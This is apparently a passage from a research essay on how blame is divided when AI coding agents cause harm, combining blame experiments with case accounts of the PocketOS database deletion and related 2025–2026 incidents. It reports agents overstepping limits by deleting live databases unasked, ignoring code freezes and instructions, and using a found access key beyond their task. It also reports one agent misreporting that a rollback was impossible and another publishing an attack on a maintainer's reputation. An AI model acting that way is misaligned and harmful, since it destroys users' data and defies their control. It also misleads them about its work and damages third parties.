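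The reports varied in how fair a chance the driver had. Some drivers had hardly any recent practice because the AI did nearly all the driving, some had to take over in torrential rain, and some had only moments before the crash. All 16 reports still averaged below 28, toward the driver's end of the scale. For two further groups of 30, the other end of the scale was the AI's developers or the company, and these groups blamed the driver almost as much. Avery uses "fumble bias" to describe the tendency to put most of the blame on the person who takes over from a machine, even if hardly anyone could have done well in that position. These results are experimental support for the moral crumple zone, which Elish had argued for from historical cases.

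People might treat anyone who receives a handoff this way, whether from a machine or a person. To test this, Avery gave 130 participants a story about a judge who follows an expert recommendation and sets bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant, a young Black man, spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. When the recommendation came from an AI, the average rating was 37.6, on the judge's side of the midpoint. When it came from a human expert, the average was 46.8, not significantly different from an equal split.

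In a final test with 80 participants, half also read a summary of research on how badly handoffs disadvantage the person receiving them. Those who read it averaged 49.4, against 38.3 for the others, so the extra fault on the judge disappeared among the readers. But the summary said outright that handoffs set people up for failure, which strongly hinted at the answer Avery was looking for.

"Bias" seems too strong for some of the car crashes. In several reports the driver had been at the wheel for half an hour or more, so blaming the driver isn't obviously a mistake. The bail result is more convincing evidence of bias because the case stayed the same and only the source of the recommendation changed, but the effect was a modest 9 points.

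Avery's participants blamed the human, while those in Carro and Lagnado's first study blamed the AI. Both results fit the rule that most of the blame goes to whoever made the last free decision before the harm. In Carro and Lagnado's study, Brown makes a request and the AI then chooses to commit a crime. In Avery's scenarios, the AI hands over to a driver or judge, who makes the final choice. An AI that hacks a bank on explicit orders also acts last, but people don't seem to regard obeying as a free decision. The exception is the software company in Study 4, which acted long before the hack and still scored highest.

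People can also blame a user for not walking away. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, the interview study described earlier, showed 28 people mock conversations in which an AI behaved badly. Some participants wondered why the user had carried on. "You can always just walk away," one said, and another would have "gone to another model". Participants were least inclined to blame the user or the programmer when the AI told someone writing a paper to embrace chaos and contradiction, which several took as a sign that it was broken or hacked. The sample is small, so this finding is only suggestive, but it agrees with Elish's view that the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame partly because their machine had plainly malfunctioned.

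### Why the driving studies disagree

Earlier studies of self-driving cars seem to conflict. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues (2021), a group that also included Awad, found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that whether people blame a machine more or less than a human depends on the comparison. Awad and colleagues put a human in the same car as the machine, and that human could be blamed for failing to correct it. Franklin and colleagues compared a car driven by a machine with one driven by a person, so there was no second driver to share the blame. A machine can receive less blame than its human partner in the first kind of study and more than a person driving in its place in the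 second.

This explanation is incomplete, because the role swap in Carro and Lagnado's Study 3 also compared a machine with a human substitute, and the human got more blame. The most likely reason is that robbing a bank is a deliberate crime, while a driving error is unintentional. People may excuse a human driver who misjudges a difficult road but expect a machine to do better. Carro and Lagnado also cite one study in which people held AI more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, and another in which they judged the two about equally responsible in healthcare.

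Agent failures resemble driving errors more than robberies, so an agent that deletes a live database could get more blame than an engineer who deletes one by mistake. A GitLab engineer who did this in 2017 got a good deal of sympathy.

### What this predicts for a lost database

If a developer tells an agent to "tidy this up" and it deletes the live database, the closest match is Brown's vague request. Lay people who knew nothing else would probably blame the agent (roughly 75 on average) more than the developer (roughly 50), though they would disagree widely about both.

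The real gap is probably smaller. Deleting things is a normal part of tidying up, whereas robbing a bank is not a normal way to meet a request for money, so readers can reasonably ask why the developer didn't say what to keep. The agent also looks less culpable than the AI in the bank story, because it misjudged what was rubbish, while the other AI chose to commit a crime.

The developer is also usually the victim. In the data-loss story, one person made a careless request and another failed to keep backups. A developer who runs an agent on her own firm's data can be at fault for both. She also receives any blame that shifts from the AI to the user or the victim. She may get some sympathy for her loss, but none of these experiments measured that.

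Further details should move the blame in fairly predictable ways:

- **The developer approved the delete command.** This puts her in the position of Avery's judge, who signed off on a machine's recommendation, and her share should rise sharply.
- **She had turned off the approval prompts.** The nearest case is Brown going shopping, and he got off lightly. But he had a negligent company beside him in the story, so without one she would probably do worse.
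- **She had told the agent not to delete anything.** No experiment here tests an ignored instruction directly. In the interviews, 20 of 28 people condemned an AI that went over the head of the person instructing it, so the agent should get more blame.
- **The maker knew that its agents did this.** The company should get a large share, and the developer's may fall.

The verdict should therefore depend on which facts readers learn first. A developer's post will naturally begin with what the agent did, which favours blaming the tool. The missing backups and the overly powerful key may come out only when someone asks about them, and blame should then shift towards the developer.

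### Why a forum might judge differently

A forum for programmers could well be harsher on the user than these averages suggest, partly because programmers may see the agent as a mere tool. In an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, summarised by Stedtler and Leventi, participants gave a robot almost as much blame as a human when the story presented it as autonomous, but only about as much as environmental factors when it did not. A programmer who thinks of an agent as a text generator with access to a command line may see it as non-autonomous and assign it similarly little blame.

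A programmer who regards the agent as a tool is in the same position as the mock jurors in their second round. They can't blame the agent, so someone else has to take its share of the blame. The programmer can blame the maker rather than the user, just as people blame the manufacturer when a power saw's guard falls off. To call the failure "user error", the programmer must also believe that a competent person would have known how the tool behaves.

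Programmers probably believe this more often than the public does, because they can think of more ways to have prevented the loss. Participants in Study 1 gave Brown only 38 out of 100 for foreseeing the losses. Forum members who make backups as part of their job would presumably give a developer a much higher score. The interview study also supports this, since experienced AI users often blamed the AI's bad behaviour on poor prompting.

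Expertise could also make people more lenient. Avery's participants stopped assigning extra fault to the judge once they had read about the problem with handoffs. A developer who knows that users approve nearly every permission prompt may be slower to condemn someone for doing the same. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Applying these findings to programmers is conjecture, because the participants were mostly lay people judging invented cases. They answered alone, without seeing which verdicts were popular, and none of the studies compared developers with anyone else. Such a comparison would be easy to run by giving a sample of each group one story about a deleted database, with and without backups. Without it, if a forum blames the user more than these participants did, it is unclear whether programmers in general share that view or only those who comment and vote.

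## The PocketOS database deletion and the argument about it

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and fleets. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post on X that had more than 6.8 million views within the week, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) for ABC News.

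Most of the known facts come from that post, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Some come only from the agent's explanation of its actions, so The Verge advised readers to treat the details with skepticism in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*.

### What happened

The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it hit a credential mismatch, a login that didn't match what the system expected. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but according to Crane it tried to "fix" the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

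The agent looked for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the firm's Railway account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with the volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the key and immediately deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and, as far as Crane could tell, the backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

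The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people turned up to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway eventually recovered the data. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who have set up no backups of their own, as Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in the company blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane had tagged Cooper on X about two days earlier, within ten minutes of the deletion.

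### When it happened

The deletion took place on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he dated it to the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. AI Incident Database's entry *Railway API* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the same date. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which puts the deletion a day late, probably because Leib confused it with Crane's post. The entry in OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April, when the press was covering the story.

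Sources also differ on when Crane announced the recovery. ABC News reports that he did so on Sunday, 26 April, while *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces his message with the date 27 April. Both dates could be right if he posted late on Sunday in America, when it was already Monday in Europe.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume. |
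| Saturday 25 April | Crane publishes his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion. |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway restores the data. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its account. |

The "30-hour outage" in some reports comes from how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote the post. The missing data came back about a day later.

Besides changing the dates, later retellings confused the companies involved. The key belonged to Railway, but Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, called it a key for Amazon's cloud service. ABC News described Cursor as Railway's product. Such mistakes matter in an argument about blame because they attribute one company's fault to another.

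### Whom Crane blamed

Crane asked readers to see the incident as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He argued that Cursor advertised protections that didn't work. Its documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, and he listed earlier incidents in which its agents had ignored instructions to stop. He also stressed that he had paid for the best model and written explicit safety rules, so no vendor could tell him he should have bought something better.

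He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they affected every customer with live data there. The company deleted volumes without confirmation, kept backups in the same volume as the data, and issued keys that allowed any operation. It was also promoting an interface for AI agents that it had announced the day before. More than 30 hours after the deletion, it still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

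He blamed the wider industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. His post ended with five demands:

1. Services should require a confirmation for destructive commands that an agent can't complete by itself.
2. Customers should be able to limit a key by operation, environment and resource.
3. Backups should sit somewhere other than the volume they protect.
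4. Hosting companies should publish how quickly they can recover data.
5. Software should enforce safety rules, because a model may ignore a written prompt.

Anthropic and Crane himself are almost absent from this list. Crane put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later post. When someone pointed out that he had hardly mentioned any fault of his own, he replied that he had owned the mistake with his customers all weekend. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist and then gets blamed for the accident.

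The airbag comparison is a stronger criticism of Cursor's advertising than of Railway's backups, because Railway's documentation did warn that deleting a volume would also delete its backups. Calling them "backups" is still misleading, since accidental deletion is one of the main reasons people keep backups.

Crane also got some things wrong. He wrote that customers couldn't limit Railway's keys to an environment, but Abdelwahab lists keys restricted to one workspace or to one environment within a project. Crane also complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, although he quoted a public reply from Cooper near the top of the same post ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible").

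### The verdicts on Hacker News

Crane submitted his post to Hacker News himself, as jeremyccrane, under the title *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. After six hours the thread had 310 points and 407 comments. Copies of the thread on other sites are incomplete, and even the full thread would only show which arguments exist, not how common they are among developers. The discussion had started by Sunday, so the early commenters probably believed the data was permanently lost.

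Some commenters blamed Crane entirely. One, lmf4lol, felt sorry for him but wrote that "the blame is entirely on the author", who had chosen to run agents without checking how Railway worked. Another, tripleee, thought the title should have been "I deleted our production database using AI".

Others blamed Railway. The commenter hu3 thought the agent's mistake was less aggravating than Railway deleting backups along with the data, which was going to cause a disaster "AI or not". Several people were appalled that the key Crane had used for domains could also delete volumes.

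Some commenters criticized Cursor's marketing. ranguna argued that Crane had trusted Cursor's promise of safeguards and had reason to expect a confirmation enforced by software. Someone replied that anyone who understands language models knows no company can control everything the models do. laszlojamf answered that "at some point you have to trust vendors," and pointed out that customers don't know how Amazon keeps its storage reliable either.

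Crane later claimed on X that the agent had been in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. One commenter thought he was exaggerating, while others had seen agents edit files in such modes. If Crane was right, this is the best argument against Cursor, because a read-only mode sounds like a hard control and he could reasonably have relied on it.

Other people divided the blame. gwerbin put a lot of it on Crane for not understanding AI well enough, but thought Railway should give its customers keys with narrower permissions whether or not they used agents.

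Hardly anyone blamed the agent. In jeremyccrane's thread, 827a wrote that you can't blame an AI for misbehaving any more than you can blame a tractor for ploughing over a groundhog's den. 59nadir was unusual in complaining that people were overlooking the model even though it had issued the command. Unlike most of Carro and Lagnado's lay participants, these commenters ruled out blaming the agent from the start, which left only people and companies to blame.

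Much of the anger was about Crane's post rather than the deletion. "Mistakes are understandable," dpark wrote. "Having no introspection or self criticism, not so much." dpark accepted that a human could easily have made the same error, but would never trust data to a company that responded this way. Someone else noticed that PocketOS was telling customers on its website about "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers".

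This probably explains a good part of the difference from GitLab in 2017. GitLab also had no working backups, but it published a list of its own failures, while Crane listed those of other companies. As gigatree pointed out, Crane wanted to warn other customers. He was also writing when his hosting company had no answer for him and he thought he had lost three months of data, so a balanced postmortem was a lot to expect.

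### Can an interface for programs ask for confirmation?

Some people mocked Crane's complaint that nothing had made the agent type DELETE. "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" asked ad_hockey. An API is an interface through which programs send commands to a service. Usually nobody is at a keyboard, and many companies' scripts depend on commands running without a confirmation prompt.

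A service can require a program to confirm a dangerous request before carrying it out. falcor84 had built APIs that first respond to such a request with a dry run, returning a list of what the service would delete and a random token. To go ahead, the caller has to send the token back. The token is valid only for that change, so if the resources have changed in the meantime, the caller has to start again.

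whartung doubted that this would stop an agent, which would just look up the second step and carry it out. On this view the solution is to restrict what the key can do. merelysounds was less sure, since an agent that receives a warning might reconsider, or might treat the warning as one more step in the task.

Whether this would have worked depends on why the agent sent the command. If it mistook the volume for a disposable part of staging, a list that named the live database might have stopped it. If it was going to clear the error by any means available, it would have sent the token back anyway. In one commenter's informal tests, Claude tended to work around blocks when told to delete something, while OpenAI's model more often stopped to ask. The commenter doubted that asking made things safer, because the person in charge gets used to clicking "continue" without reading. That habit fits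 Anthropic's figures on approval prompts.

The joke about typing DELETE also doesn't apply to what Crane demanded at the end of his post, which was a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email. This would have worked as long as the agent couldn't read his messages. But as Someone1234 objected, it would also prevent anyone from automating deletions, which companies have good reasons to do with test systems.

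A delay seems better than a confirmation question, because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement at the moment of deletion. dabinat suggested holding deleted data for a few hours, which is a small burden on the provider and leaves the customer grateful "even if it's 100% user error". Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident. The earlier arrangement is hard to defend, because Railway had built protection against mistaken deletions but left it off the route that programs use.

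Railway also had a recent warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the same command to delete the wrong one of two volumes and lost a live database. In the support thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee didn't offer a disaster backup. If Railway keeps one for every customer, it isn't clear why PocketOS got its data back while this customer was referred to the documentation.

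### The key whose powers Crane didn't know

Crane wrote that he would never have stored the key if he had known it could delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. 9dev rejected this, writing "you issued it without deciding on permissions". Another commenter compared it to handing someone a gun and then protesting that you never asked the shop to load it. They argued that if a form doesn't ask what a key should be able to do, you should assume the key can do everything.

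The best reply was that, in practice, nobody tests a new key against all of the hundreds of commands a large online service accepts. Developers rely on the company to explain what the key can do.

Abdelwahab largely conceded this point. He wrote that a narrower key existed, but "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and the easiest path produced a key with too much power. A company has little reason to admit this unless it is true. Other Railway customers were less forgiving. One wrote in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that people would be fine if they didn't leave a live key "in a random file like this guy did".

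Keeping keys away from an agent can be hard. On Hacker News, sfink described testing this by asking Claude Code, running in a restricted environment, to find its own access key. Claude Code found the key in a couple of minutes in its settings folder, which sfink had left readable because the program seemed to need it. sfink deleted all the keys, made a new one and carried on without fixing the problem.

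Under the path model, Crane had a duty to look after the key, but Railway's design partly excuses him because it reduced his capacity to see the danger. The design doesn't excuse him for not keeping a separate backup, because he could have read where Railway kept its backups and copied the data somewhere else. That copy would also have protected him from a broken disk or a typing mistake, so he didn't need to know about agents to want one. Several commenters cited the old 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one at another site.

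A narrower key might not have prevented the deletion, either. dpark read the post as showing that staging and the live system shared one volume, in which case even a key restricted to staging could have deleted it. Sharing a volume would be a serious mistake by PocketOS, but the evidence for it comes from the agent's confession, which many of Crane's critics thought worthless.

### What the confession explains

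Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply began by quoting an instruction, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued "and that's exactly what I did". According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It concluded, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presented the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

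pierrekin argued that asking an agent why it did something misunderstands how agents work. The model receives the text of the session so far, including the question, and produces a plausible continuation. According to pierrekin, it has no access to what went on inside it when it sent the command, so it can only construct reasons afterwards from that text. Another commenter illustrated this with a story in which the model writes that Count Dracula attacks a cow instead of a human. When someone asks Dracula why, the model has him confess that he prefers the blood of virgins. That answer fits the story but doesn't explain why the model chose the cow.

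vidarh answered that people do this too, citing experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. In a well-known example, one hemisphere sees a chicken's foot and the other a snowy field, and the patient picks pictures of a chicken and a shovel. Asked about the shovel, the patient explains that it is for cleaning out the chicken coop. Some commenters objected that such patients tell us little about healthy people. Even if vidarh is right, the comparison is a reason to trust people's explanations less, and it doesn't make the agent's any better. vidarh's more useful suggestion was to treat the answer as a guess about what in the session had triggered the behaviour.

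In jeremyccrane's thread, XenophileJKO also cited Anthropic's research on introspection, in which models could sometimes report on their own internal states. sumeno quoted the same research to show that most of the time they can't. The two nearly agreed, since both accepted that models have limited access to their internal states at best. sumeno pointed out that a user can't tell which answers are accurate.

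Parts of the confession can be checked without trusting the agent. Crane had the command, and he confirmed that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and those of his own project. But nobody can check the agent's claims that it guessed and that it believed the volume belonged only to staging.

The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that didn't cover what it had done. The Cursor rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The command that deleted the database went to Railway and didn't involve git. The agent applied the rule anyway, reasoning that deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push". That's sensible, but it isn't what the rule says, so Crane was wrong to treat the confession as a precise list of the rules the agent had broken. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently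 Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asked how anyone could expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately, and added that such a forceful confession "would certainly make me worry that the mistake was mine".

The confession is best read as evidence for Crane's fifth demand. It suggests that the model had been given the rules and broke them anyway. We can't tell from it how much of the blame belongs to Cursor, Anthropic or Crane.

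### A complaint that AI may have written

Many readers thought Crane had used a language model to write his post. They pointed to its style, including a run of short phrases beginning with "No". pierrekin found this "darkly comical", and josephg called it a Greek tragedy in which a man learns that AI is untrustworthy and immediately has it speak for him. Crane didn't deny it. When a commenter called him an "AI slopper", he jokingly accepted the name and insisted that there was "tremendous truth in the post".

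Some doubted the whole story because of its writing style. One person suspected a hoax after failing to find PocketOS online, until another found company news going back to 2021. Railway's account then confirmed the key, the command and the immediate deletion.

The way Crane wrote his post affects how far to trust the details that Railway didn't confirm. He didn't check it closely, since it contradicts itself about whether Cooper had replied. Critics also took the writing as a sign of his character, because he seemed to be delegating his explanation to the same kind of tool that had just deleted his database. That is a fair observation about his habits, but it doesn't make Railway's backups any better. Crane told ABC News that he remained "extremely bullish on AI".

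### "AI didn't delete your database, you did"

The following week, Brajeshwar posted the essay *AI didn't delete your database, you did* to Hacker News, where it got 544 points and 302 comments. The essay's author, a software developer, wrote that Crane's post lacked accountability and that "you can't blame a tool for your own mistakes".

He told a story from 2010, when he deployed software by copying folders by hand. He edited the wrong command and deleted the main copy of his company's code. The lead developer restored it and told him to write a script so that nobody could make that mistake again. He concluded that Crane, too, should look at his process instead of interrogating the agent. He also asked why an API that could delete a whole database existed, and compared it to a self-destruct button on a car's dashboard that a toddler will eventually press.

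The button comparison weakens the essay's title, because Railway built the command that the button represents. One reader replied under the essay that PocketOS was only a customer and had not built the command. Another defended the title, arguing that Railway's documentation made clear that its backups were only snapshots and that its terms did not guarantee against data loss.

A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the 2010 story could support the opposite conclusion. The author's mistake was harmless because the version control system kept every earlier version of the code. If the system had destroyed the code and all the backups at once, people would have written angry articles about it. The essay's remedy was also weak, because the scripts companies use to automate their infrastructure send the same kind of delete command, and an error in one could also have wiped the database.

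Readers also disagreed about what kind of tool an agent is. One reader, who had once wiped the wrong disk with a partitioning program and blamed nobody else, took the same view of language models. Another objected that ordinary tools don't write their own scripts or pursue goals that conflict with the user's instructions. The first reader answered, "Then that is also on me for using a tool that I can't control." This position is consistent, but it makes the user responsible for anything an agent does, however badly its maker designed it.

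In Brajeshwar's thread, eqvinox pointed out that professional tools often have few protections, and a soldering iron has none. Another commenter preferred the example of table saws, some of which have a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. The commenter wrote that "The table saw didn't cut off your finger, you did" may be true but is no reason to leave out the brake.

In the top comment, paroneayea rejected the essay's whole perspective, arguing that developers are building on tools that can't answer for what they do, so the companies that make large claims for those tools should answer for them. Someone who had studied the sociology of technology replied that a company can use software to shift risk onto other people. It hires a person to "supervise" a system that nobody could supervise properly, then fires that person when the system fails. This is close to Elish's moral crumple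 zone, but it doesn't describe Crane very well, since he ran the company himself.

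## How the verdict varied across other incidents of 2025 and 2026

Jer Crane of PocketOS had no separate backup and blamed almost everyone but himself. Commenters held both against him, and we can't tell from his case alone which mattered more. Other victims are useful comparisons. Alexey Grigorev lost a database and publicly blamed himself, while Scott Shambaugh was attacked by an agent he had never run.

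### Replit and Gemini CLI, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for founders of software companies, isn't a professional programmer. In July 2025 he was trying Replit out and posting about his progress on X. After about nine days the agent deleted his live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

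Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The freeze was an instruction that nothing in Replit enforced, although Fortune (2025) called it "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems". When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked at some empty query results. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," it wrote, though the project was less than two weeks old. It also told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked.

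Lemkin blamed the product. He accepted that every tool has flaws, but asked how anyone could use this one for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Some commenters on Hacker News thought it unwise to give a language model access to a live database, and pointed out that the freeze had already failed once before the deletion. Others blamed Replit for selling to people who couldn't be expected to know the risk. Its chief executive had said in an interview that January that the company no longer cared about professional coders, so it had little reason to expect its customers to behave like professionals. One commenter was put off by Lemkin's interrogation of the agent, which looked like an attempt to bully it as if it were a person.

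In the same month, a product manager who writes as Anuraag lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, after asking it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. He blamed the agent for never checking that the folder existed. The agent wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically", an even more abject confession than the one from Replit's agent. But he had only been experimenting, so the loss mattered much less than Lemkin's would have.

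### An owner who blamed himself

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose free online courses have had more than 100,000 sign-ups. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website when the agent deleted the live database behind those courses. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The story spread in the first week of March.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions and records everything it has built in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and started building it again. He noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates.

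While it did so, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it, overwriting the current state file. The agent then proposed using Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to remove the leftovers. Grigorev saw this and let it go ahead. But destroy removes everything listed in the state file, which now described the live system.

The nightly backups vanished along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

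Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, said "This incident was my fault" in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He had let the agent run commands he should have run himself, and he had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup. He also volunteered that Claude had advised him to keep the two websites separate, and that he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

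If Crane's critics were angry mainly because he criticised himself so little, Grigorev should have had a much gentler reception. He did get some credit. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* blamed "improper supervision" but called him brave for describing it. On Hacker News, in dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), kami23 thanked him for sharing the story and admitted to ignoring good advice from Claude too.

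Most commenters in that thread still blamed him, often citing his own admissions. fny listed three mistakes, all taken from the post, starting with the advice he had overruled. grizmaldi pointed out that Terraform shows its plan before carrying it out so that somebody can read it. sealthedeal thought an employee who did the same would have been fired and perhaps sued for negligence. One commenter called him a "crying dev baby" who was blaming AI, although he had written the opposite.

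gneray told the critics to hold their tongues, because nobody checks everything an agent does as carefully as they would check their own work. Several people replied that they did, or that they would never let an agent near live infrastructure. Anthropic's figures on approval prompts suggest that gneray was right about most users, although letting an agent run a command called "destroy" is a worse lapse than skimming a routine prompt.

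A few people focused on the infrastructure rather than on Grigorev. mrweasel called Terraform's state file "a fairly broken concept" and had seen Terraform propose deleting critical systems more than once. otterley, a former Amazon employee, first blamed Terraform for deleting the backups, then explained in a correction that Amazon's database service deletes its automatic backups along with the database by default.

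This is much like the arrangement at Railway that appalled so many people in April, but it caused far less anger. One reason may be that commenters focus on whomever the owner blames. They argued about Railway's design after Crane accused the company, but mostly about Grigorev after he accused himself. An owner who takes all the blame may therefore draw attention away from a vendor's poor default. Amazon also found Grigorev's data quickly, which probably helped limit the anger.

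Commenters in another thread, vanburen's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including database* (2026), argued over the headline. wpm wanted it to say that the developers "let" Claude Code delete the database, since the program "does what you tell it". pgwhalen objected that it doesn't necessarily do that, but "it may do what you let it". pgwhalen's wording better describes Grigorev's case, because he permitted a command without understanding what it would remove.

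Commenters in the same thread discussed whether a tool can be held accountable. prymitive argued that a person who deletes a live system has to explain it and loses colleagues' trust, while people shrug when a tool does it twice. true_religion answered that AI companies' reputations do suffer, because customers can in effect fire Claude by switching to a competitor.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks. He also said he had explicitly told the agent that the system was live, and that it must not touch the system and should show him a list before deleting anything. His original post made neither point clearly. Knowing about the skipped checks would have made his critics even harsher, but knowing about his instructions might have moved some of the blame to the agent. He continued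 to say that Claude was not to blame.

### 48,000 files and an unusual kind of folder

In September 2026 a developer named Craig posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. "This can't be real," he wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

He was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. For the last one the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which he called the mirror.

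Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports the developer's explanation. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed these links and deleted the files they led to. The log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

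The script also damaged the project's version history, because Git stores that history in a folder inside the project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. When the script finished, the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." Craig admitted that he had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. A bot that summarises Reddit discussions reported that the community's verdict was clear and that Craig was getting roasted for neglecting basic development practices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, summed up the reaction as "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", using an abbreviation for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences. The bot's summary is a poor substitute for counting replies and may well have understated disagreement, but the press accounts describe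 the same reaction.

Craig's critics blamed him for having only one copy of his work, even though he had given the agent the right instruction. The agent violated it because of junctions, a feature that many developers rarely have to think about. His critics could fault him for the missing copy without believing that he should have foreseen this problem.

Some of the advice Craig received was less sensible. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that people stressed using version control before letting an AI work on such code. Craig was already using it but lacked a recent copy on another machine.

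Craig's missing copy also didn't cause the deletion. The agent wrote a script to delete a folder full of links and ran it without checking where they led. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows unless the user has WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. Craig might have caught the error by reading the script, if he knew how it would treat the links. It seems fair to hold him responsible for not having a copy, and to hold the agent and its maker mostly responsible for the deletion. The Reddit verdict, at least as the bot reported it, didn't separate the two failures.

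### A victim who had not run the agent

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted each contribution to have a human behind it who understood the change. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology.

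The standard criticisms of the victim didn't apply here. Shambaugh hadn't given the agent any access or switched off any prompts, and backups can't repair a damaged reputation. User-blame fell instead on whoever was running the agent, and at first nobody knew who that was. An anonymous person later claimed to be the operator, described the project as a social experiment, and denied having ordered the attack. That denial is a weak defence because it more or less confirms the complaint, which was that someone had let an agent publish anything about real people without checking it.

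Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his. This fits the idea that readers side with whichever account they read first.

### A deletion that no agent may have caused

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series that the channel TV4 was due to show from 22 November. Its anonymous sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim that morning under a headline that stated it as fact. TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it didn't know about any AI involvement. By the afternoon, Euronews had phrased the claim as a question in *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of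 a Swedish reality show?* (2026).

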